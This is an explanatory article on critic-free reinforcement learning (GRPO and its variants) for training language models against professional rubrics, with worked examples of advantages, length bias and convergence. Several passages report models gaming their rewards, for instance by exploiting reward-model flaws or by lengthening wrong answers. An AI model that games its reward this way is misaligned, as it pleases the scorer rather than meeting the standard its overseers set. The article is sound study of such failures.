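# Critic-free policy optimisation for aligning language models with domain-specific standards

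## Domain standards, rewards and the role of the critic

Critic-free policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement-learning methods for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Older methods used a second neural network, the critic, to estimate what score to expect, whereas critic-free methods estimate it from the scores themselves. The best-known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics, where a program can check the result. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, teaching and other professional fields, where the score has to be based on the field's own standards for good work.

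### Domain standards

A domain standard is a field's definition of a good answer, written as separate criteria that an expert could check. Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a hospital's chat service that he has had crushing chest pain for half an hour. The hospital's clinicians have set three criteria for this question: the answer must name a heart attack as a possible cause, tell him to call an ambulance immediately, and ask about allergies and bleeding before suggesting aspirin. The model replies: "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now, and chew an aspirin while you wait." The reply meets the first two criteria but fails the third. If all three count equally, it scores two thirds. This score is the reward, which training tries to increase.

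A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, which a program can compare with a key, and a program can check code by running tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the mathematical case as the simplest kind of standard, a list with a single criterion that a program can check. Most practical work falls outside that case, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because no program can verify whether the answer is correct. Two doctors could write quite different replies to the man with chest pain and both meet every criterion. Experts have now written lists of criteria for several professions, including those for law and finance in *PRBench* (2025).

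A model can also know the subject and still fail to meet the standard. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) sets out an eight-criterion standard for tutoring children aged about 11 to 14 who program a simulated robot. For the most common type of question, one criterion requires a hint that leaves the solution to the pupil, so a correct program can be a bad answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 20 billion parameters, earned 6% of the points on that criterion because it kept giving the fix. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for code scored 52% overall, while a general Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 79%. The test has only 17 questions, so the ranking is approximate.

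Experts do not always agree on whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that answers students' questions about postponed exams at a Canadian university. Three people rated its replies from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on 89.7% of items when rating whether the policy documents supported the reply, and on 55.8% when rating whether the reply was correct. A reward based on the correctness criterion would carry that disagreement into training.

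### Why institutions want small models

Much of the work on professional standards uses small models, with up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which an institution can run on its own hardware. The most common reason given is privacy. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, cite European law, which restricts the transfer of health data outside the Union, and American legal ethics guidance, which says lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports that hospitals in many countries do not permit outside language-model services for clinical data. Schools hold grades and other sensitive records, and *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*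 (2026) argues for models that run on a school's server or a pupil's own computer.

Alkiek and colleagues acknowledge that a contract with a vendor can cover confidential data. Such a contract also requires legal review, IT staff and a budget for every query, and many smaller organisations have none of these. In September 2026, frontier models cost 50 dollars per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

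Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, calculated the cost of labelling the age of brain haemorrhages in head-scan reports. Their 12-billion-parameter model, running locally, cost about six dollars to set up and about 0.016 cents per report, against 0.24 cents for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 100 reports from one institution, further training raised the model's score from 0.667 to 0.845, where 1 is perfect, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.850. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much better, so the result supports using small models for narrow tasks but little else. Mansuri and colleagues also value the fixed model file, because a hospital can keep using the exact local model it validated, whereas a vendor can change or withdraw a hosted one.

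Large models with downloadable weights would also solve the privacy problem, but Farinas and colleagues judge the biggest of them out of reach for most institutions. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) raises the same difficulty for dental schools and networks of small practices. However, *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) reports that small models without special training often perform worse than larger ones on clinical tasks, a gap that training towards a standard is meant to close.

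LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed for such training by freezing the model's original weights and training a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, thin matrices of width 8 hold about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that, with LoRA at that width and compressed weights, their training fits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

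### From a reward to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is the policy. It is a probability distribution over answers, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. In each round of training, the policy samples an answer to a prompt token by token, a scorer returns the reward $r(x,y)$, and an optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to make answers with high rewards more probable.

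Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also raises the probability of answers, but they are example answers from people or from another model, and SFT pushes them all up with equal weight. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that one formula covers both kinds of training. In its basic reinforcement-learning form, the policy gradient, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

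$J$ is the average reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The formula describes SFT if the reward is always 1 and the answers are examples rather than the policy's own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that uses this formula directly, as supervised learning on the model's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so it doesn't need to be differentiable and can come from a clinician's checklist.

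The trouble lies in estimating the average from a handful of sampled answers. Take a policy with one parameter and two possible answers, A and B, each with probability 0.5. A scores 9 out of 10 and B scores 7. For the simplest such policy (a logistic one) the direction term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, where a positive update favours A. Sampling A gives an update of 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and sampling B gives 7 × (−0.5) = −3.5. The average, 0.5, rightly favours A, but half the time the single sample is B and the update goes the wrong way. Subtracting a fixed number, the baseline, from both rewards changes the individual updates and leaves their average alone:

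| Baseline | Update if A | Update if B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | −5.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The average stays put because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ removes from the expected gradient the quantity

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

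The argument holds only if the baseline does not depend on the particular answer sampled. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states this condition in full. A baseline that violates it can bias the gradient and lead to a worse final policy.

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, and its sign and size determine the update. The reply about chest pain, with its reward of 0.67, becomes more likely if the baseline is 0.5 and less likely if it is 0.8. A near-optimal baseline is the average reward that the current policy earns on the prompt, which is 8 in the table. That average varies by prompt and changes as the policy improves, so any practical method must keep estimating it.

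### The older pipeline

Wang and colleagues describe the three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind early chat models. The pipeline began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers. Human labellers then ranked several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine. Engineers used these rankings to train a reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. Under the usual formula, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance.

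The last stage trained the policy against the reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm. PPO uses each batch of answers for several updates and limits how far those updates can go. For each token, it divides the new probability by the probability when the answer was generated. Once this ratio leaves a set range in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. With the common limit of 20% either way, a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.10 stops contributing once its probability rises above 0.12.

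A second restraint, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's answer distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model, usually the model after SFT. It discourages text that the reference model would almost never produce, even when that text scores well.

### What the critic predicts and what it costs

PPO gets its baseline from the critic, which predicts the reward a finished answer will receive, given the prompt or a partly written answer. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the actual reward. In the chest-pain case, the critic might predict 0.5 from the question alone and 0.7 once the answer includes "call an ambulance now". The rise of 0.2 counts in favour of those words, whereas a single reward at the end of the answer would not show which words helped.

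PPO can rely on the critic's intermediate predictions to varying degrees. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that relying on them heavily usually makes the updates less noisy, but any error in the critic then biases the gradient. The proof that a baseline adds no bias does not cover this use, because the predictions also replace part of the reward.

The critic is usually another large language model. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work through a computer's command line, uses a second full-size copy of the policy's architecture, with the part that outputs words replaced by one that outputs a single number. PPO training therefore typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) adds that the policy and the critic sometimes share parameters to save memory.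 At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a separate critic of the same size take up 16 GB each. Fully training either one also requires several times that much memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A hospital department with one or two graphics cards may therefore have enough memory to train a model without a critic but not with one.

A critic also needs its own training before it is useful. *T1* trained its critic for a full pass over about 15,000 tasks before updating the policy. The critic's accuracy was sensitive to settings. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, doubling the critic's learning rate raised its explained variance from −39 to +0.11. A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean, so the critic with the lower learning rate was far worse than guessing the mean. Bad predictions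 can make the updates noisier. In the last row of the table above, a baseline of 20 spreads the updates more widely than no baseline. *EVPO* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where critics are often inaccurate because rewards are sparse and the range of possible texts is so large.

Some of the critic's errors are systematic. Engineers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model, which the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists as a source of bias. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares critics' predictions with the average outcome of many continuations from the same point in an answer. Within an answer, the true expected reward changed sharply while the predictions stayed comparatively flat. If a reply goes wrong at the words "see your doctor next week", such a critic barely lowers its prediction, and training penalises the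 phrase too little.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, call the critic a major source of instability and trace part of it to answers that hit the length limit before they finish. In their coding runs with a 9-billion-parameter model, the reward under ordinary PPO collapsed repeatedly. Dropping the unfinished answers from training altogether can remove the incentive to finish. Suppose finished answers earn 0.6 on average, unfinished ones earn nothing, and half of all answers are unfinished. The correct baseline is 0.3, which gives finished answers a positive advantage on average, so the policy learns to finish. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, which reduces their average advantage to zero and removes that incentive. When Zhou and colleagues dropped unfinished answers from training, nearly all answers ended up unfinished, even as the reward among the completed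 ones rose. Keeping the unfinished answers in the critic's training helped, and with two further changes to that training PPO stayed stable on all three tasks tested, though with only one run per method and task. These changes seem to fix the instability, but they add components that need tuning.

PPO with a critic was the standard method in early training from human feedback. Wei and colleagues date the turn away from it to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and trained with GRPO. Open-source developers have since largely abandoned critics because they use memory, complicate training and make unreliable predictions. In April 2026, *EVPO* described GRPO's approach as dominant. Interest in critics has since revived somewhat, mainly for long tasks in which a model takes many steps. GRPO estimates the baseline by having the policy answer the same prompt several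 times and taking the mean reward, which avoids a second network but requires generating and scoring more answers.

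## Computing the update from a group of answers

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues objected to the critic's size and to its having to predict a value at every token when the reward model usually scored only the finished answer. They also noted that GRPO suits reward models because both rely on comparisons between answers to the same question. They used a learned reward model for their own rewards. Their model solved 46.8% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark after SFT and 51.7% after GRPO.

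### From rewards to advantages

A round of GRPO starts with a prompt $x$. The policy samples $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, a scorer gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

The group's mean reward $\bar r$ is the baseline. The standard deviation $\sigma_r$ measures how widely the rewards spread around it.

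Suppose the policy writes four answers to the man with chest pain, and all four recommend aspirin. The hospital's three criteria count equally, as before.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take an aspirin and see your doctor next week | none | 0 | −0.50 | −1.34 |
| B: chew an aspirin and call an ambulance now | ambulance | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
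| C: this could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now and chew an aspirin | heart attack, ambulance | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| D: as C, but asks about allergies and bleeding first | all three | 1 | 0.50 | 1.34 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373. The update makes C and D more likely and A and B less likely, and it weights A and D three times as heavily as B and C.

GRPO then assigns the whole answer's advantage to every token in it. In answer C, the advice to chew an aspirin therefore gets +0.45, although it breaks the third criterion. Similar advice appears in A and B, with advantages of −1.34 and −0.45, so training on the whole group tends to make it less likely. GRPO separates good phrases from bad ones only through such overlaps between answers. Shao and colleagues also described a version for scorers that grade each step of an answer. It normalises the step scores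 across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards.

### The full objective

GRPO keeps PPO's arrangement of using a batch of answers for one or more updates. Call the policy that wrote the answers $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For token $t$ of answer $i$, the probability ratio compares the current policy with that older one:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

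Training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\Big], \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\},$$

where $L_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, $|y_i|$ is that answer's length in tokens, and the expectation runs over prompts and sampled groups. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the minimum takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values. The limit works as in PPO and also applies to falls in probability: with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a negative advantage that began at 0.10 stops contributing below 0.08.

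Clipping does nothing when each batch is used for only one update, because every ratio is then 1. DeepSeekMath was trained that way. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, reused batches when training Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over the same answers, and by 16 it had collapsed in most configurations. They point out that a token's gradient vanishes beyond the clipping limit, so nothing pulls its probability back. They replaced clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1, which kept training stable for longer at similar accuracy.

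The last term is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$ (0.04 in DeepSeekMath):

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1.$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The older pipeline subtracted its penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts its penalty directly into the objective, so the penalty does not enter the advantages.

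Many later projects on mathematical reasoning drop the penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, whereas a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Most professional standards need a reward model or a judge, so this reason for dropping the penalty doesn't apply to them.

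### Near-ties and exact ties

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. The advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards, so rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 both give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as the chest-pain group.

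A reward model trained to predict experts' scores is unlikely to be accurate to the third decimal place. The order of the last four answers may reflect incidental differences in phrasing, yet GRPO gives them the same weight as four answers that range from dangerous to fully correct. Implementations often add a small constant to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would lower the top advantage in that group only from 1.34 to 1.23.

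If all four rewards are exactly 0.700, there is no update, because the formula gives zero divided by zero, which Vojnovic and Yun define as zero. Right-or-wrong rewards are either all equal or clearly spread out. Even in a group of eight with only one right answer, the standard deviation is 0.33. Continuous rewards from a neural network almost never tie exactly, so a group of equally good answers still produces a full-sized update.

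*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how, in image generation, reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images, GRPO magnified the small gaps, and the image model learned to exploit the reward models' flaws. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth, the minimum error becomes a hundred times as high, other things being equal.

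Capping a reward does not prevent the problem. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The total extra reward per episode had a fixed cap, but the normalised advantages did not, and training collapsed. The harm from near-ties in professional text depends on how much of a reward model's ranking of closely scored answers is error, which none of these three works measured.

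Exact ties are the main difficulty with right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers ties with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight tie, almost always because every answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would tie. The share can rise during training, as in *PAPO* (2026), where it went from about 40% to 69% of samples for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model while accuracy levelled off. A rubric with several criteria allows more distinct scores, so groups should tie less often.

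*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant that discards tied groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. It also sets separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in a token's probability. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding tied groups removes most of the hardest and easiest prompts, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that filtering raised the training objective but not accuracy, and used more compute. Its explanation is less convincing, because it assumes that the filter can remove the correct answers from a group, whereas DAPO discards whole groups. The filter is of little use with a continuous reward anyway, because it discards only groups whose rewards are exactly equal and keeps those whose rewards barely differ, such as a group ranging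 from 0.700 to 0.703.

### The baseline and the standard deviation

The group mean includes the reward of the answer it is compared with, so it seems to break the condition that a baseline must not depend on the answer sampled. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids the difficulty by averaging only the other answers:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

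*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to training from human feedback and reported better results than with PPO. RLOO treats a whole answer as a single action and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the chest-pain group, the rewards for the three answers other than D average 0.33, so D's advantage is 0.67.

GRPO's own mean turns out to be harmless. The sum of all the rewards equals $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, and dividing by $G$ and subtracting from $r_i$ gives

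$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

Bay and Yearick use this identity to show that subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant, which a change in learning rate can compensate for. For D, multiplying the RLOO advantage of 0.67 by three quarters gives 0.5, the figure in the earlier table. A single change in learning rate can't compensate for the division by $\sigma_r$, because $\sigma_r$ varies from prompt to prompt.

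Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (GRPO "done right"), which omits that division and the division by answer length. The top answer in a group of four then receives these advantages:

| Rewards in the group | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.34 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | 1.34 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

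Without the division, a reward difference of 0.003 has a proportionally small effect, and prompts with widely spread scores have the most influence on the batch's update. This is desirable if the spread reflects real differences in quality, but a drawback if the scorer just uses more of its scale on some questions.

Liu and colleagues had another reason for the change, which they call difficulty bias. Dividing by a small $\sigma_r$ gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and describes the advantages on such questions as larger than those on evenly split ones. For right-or-wrong rewards, a result by Bay and Yearick corrects this picture. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average gradient direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of the right answers and $\bar s_-$ for that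 of the wrong ones. Setting clipping and the KL penalty aside, one group's update is exactly

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma_r\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma_r^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

A group of eight answers split evenly between right and wrong has $\sigma_r = 0.5$, and one with a single right answer has $\sigma_r = 0.33$. If the directions differ equally in both groups, the lopsided group's update is 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. Both methods give lopsided groups smaller updates, but the reduction is smaller under GRPO.

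With large groups, training without the division maximises the success rate $p$, whereas GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO, an improvement from 5% to 10% therefore counts nearly twice as much as one from 50% to 55%. An institution may want this extra weight on hard questions. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each reduced to a single success probability, and GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also defends the division, on the grounds that it automatically adjusts the step size to each prompt.

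Dropping the division can also do harm when one reward combines several requirements. In *GDPO* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the required format 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time after GRPO without the division. *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately, much as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) does for separate dimensions of quality. The case for dividing is thus strongest when the scores are exact and the prompts vary in difficulty, and weakest for a single continuous score with errors about as large as the differences between answers.

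### Why answers grow longer

Dr. GRPO also removes the factor $1/|y_i|$. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the basic policy gradient gives every token the weight $\hat{A}_i$, however long the answer is. With the factor, GRPO instead gives each token the weight $\hat{A}_i/|y_i|$.

The effect on the objective is easiest to see with a fixed baseline $b$, no division by $\sigma_r$ and all ratios equal to 1. The expected update for a prompt is then

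$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-b}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-b}{|y|}\right].$$

Training therefore raises the advantage per token, which is an answer's reward minus the baseline, divided by its length in tokens. With a baseline of 0.5, a right answer (reward 1) has an advantage per token of 0.005 if it is 100 tokens long and 0.0005 if it is 1,000. For a wrong answer (reward 0), the values at those lengths are −0.005 and −0.0005. The policy can therefore raise its advantage per token by making right answers shorter and wrong answers longer, without getting any more questions right.

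Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward was improving more slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO, but their growth was limited under Dr. GRPO. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was no lower. DeepSeek's reasoning model had shown the same steady lengthening, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. The bias from dividing by length offers a partial explanation for this lengthening. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it.

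*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the account with a different method, a form of repeated fine-tuning on the model's own answers. Training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

Dr. GRPO replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant such as the maximum answer length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a group count equally, but a token in a group of long answers has less weight than one in a group of short answers.

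### Clipping whole answers and comparing pairs

Token-by-token clipping can also cause trouble in long answers, where individual ratios vary a great deal. Zheng and colleagues responded in 2025 with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which *HISPO* (2026) sets out in full. It replaces the separate ratios with their geometric mean,

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

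and clips the answer as a whole. Take a three-token answer with a positive advantage and ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9. With a 20% limit, GRPO drops the first token from the update and keeps the other two. The geometric mean is about 1.11, so under GSPO all three tokens stay in with the same weight. GSPO still divides by answer length, so it does not correct the length bias.

The improvement seems to come from clipping whole answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO-style training on a 30-billion-parameter model with and without weighting by the ratio, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

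Another line of work changes how the answers in a group are compared. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, argue that a mean and a standard deviation discard information about which answers beat which. They build the advantage from pairs:

$$A_\lambda(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(r_i - r_j\big)\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}{\tau}\right).$$

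The sigmoid function turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply it does so. The weight is above one half if the policy assigned answer $i$ a higher probability than answer $j$. If every weight were one half, the sum would equal half the RLOO advantage, because the average of $r_i - r_j$ over the other answers is $r_i - b_i$. All the new information therefore comes from the weights, which depend on the log-probability of the whole answer. This log-probability usually falls with length, so longer answers will tend to receive smaller weights.

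For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, LamPO averaged 53.6% on four mathematics and science tests, compared with 51.4% for GRPO, 51.9% for DAPO and 52.1% for GSPO. Its default setup included an extra reward for overlap with a reference solution. Without that reward, LamPO scored 89.2% on one of the tests, a 500-problem subset of MATH, where GRPO scored 89.3%, but LamPO still led by about three points on a 2024 competition test.

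Yuan and colleagues warn that pairwise gaps may amplify the errors of noisy or subjective reward models. Their basic formula does not divide by $\sigma_r$, so gaps of 0.003 remain small, but their algorithm optionally normalises within the group, which would again inflate such gaps. A later pairwise method, *Range-GRPO* (2026), builds on Dr. GRPO and compares intervals of reward.

### What the update converges to

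Standard training with a KL penalty has a known optimum. If the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Vojnovic and Yun derive the corresponding result for GRPO. They look for a stationary policy, one that further updates would leave unchanged, and ignore clipping. Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage of answer $y$ in groups whose other members come from the policy itself. The average of $a(y)$ over the policy's own answers is zero, and every answer that the stationary policy still produces satisfies

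$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}.$$

The policy appears on both sides of the equation because $a(y)$ depends on the competing answers. As good answers become more common, their advantage over the rest of the group shrinks, and the process settles once no remaining answer has an average advantage of $\beta$ or more.

The practical difference lies in how much the size of a reward gap matters. Consider a question with two possible answers, each with a reference probability of 50%, and the DeepSeekMath setting $\beta = 0.04$. The two formulas give the following probabilities for the better-scoring answer:

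| Reward gap | Standard optimum | GRPO with large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 51.9% | 99.96% |
| 0.03 | 67.9% | 99.96% |
| 0.3 | 99.94% | 99.96% |

GRPO trains the model to give the better-scoring answer almost every time, however small the gap in score, because dividing by $\sigma_r$ removes the gap's size. Under the standard objective, a negligible gap would produce only a negligible preference. With large groups, the better-scoring answer ends with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, or 99.8%, even if the reference model almost never gives it.

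Random scoring errors do less damage than consistent ones. In groups of two, the advantage depends only on which answer scores higher. If a fixed reward model always scores one answer 0.003 higher, that answer's probability ends at 98%. If a judge's scores vary between gradings and the same answer wins 52% of comparisons, its probability ends at 71%. A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repeated scoring does not average out its errors.

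GRPO's penalty also differs from the standard one. Shao and colleagues describe $D_{i,t}$ as an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Its value is unbiased on freshly sampled answers, but training uses its gradient, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows is biased. Vojnovic and Yun find that at a stationary policy this gradient matches the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$.

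If the policy makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as the reference model does, the standard penalty pushes its probability down with a strength of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, relative to an answer whose probability has not changed. This strength grows with the ratio. GRPO's penalty pushes down with a strength of 0.999, and its downward push can never exceed 1. It is therefore weaker against strange text that happens to score well, but much stronger against abandoning answers that the reference model would give.

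These results describe where unlimited training would end for a policy that can represent any distribution, but real runs stop earlier. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO's success rate converges, under mild assumptions, to a limit above the reference model's success rate, and stays close to that limit when optimisation is inexact. The proof applies to success as the reward defines it, whether or not the reward measures quality.

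Vojnovic and Yun also consider changing both features. Dropping the division by $\sigma_r$, as Dr. GRPO does, restores the standard reward term up to a factor of $1 - 1/G$. Multiplying the penalty by the ratio of new to old probabilities gives the standard KL divergence. With both changes, the optimum again has the exponential form and depends on the size of reward gaps.

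## What is saved and lost without a critic

Training without a critic saves the memory and computation that a second large network would need, and avoids that network's prediction errors. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a critic must process every sampled answer and then update its parameters, because the expected reward changes as the policy improves. A reward model only processes the answers, since its parameters are fixed.

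Without a critic, the policy has to write several answers to every prompt, and a scorer has to grade them all. Every token in an answer also gets the same credit, whether it raised the score or lowered it. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) adds that training cannot use a group of answers until the policy has finished the slowest one.

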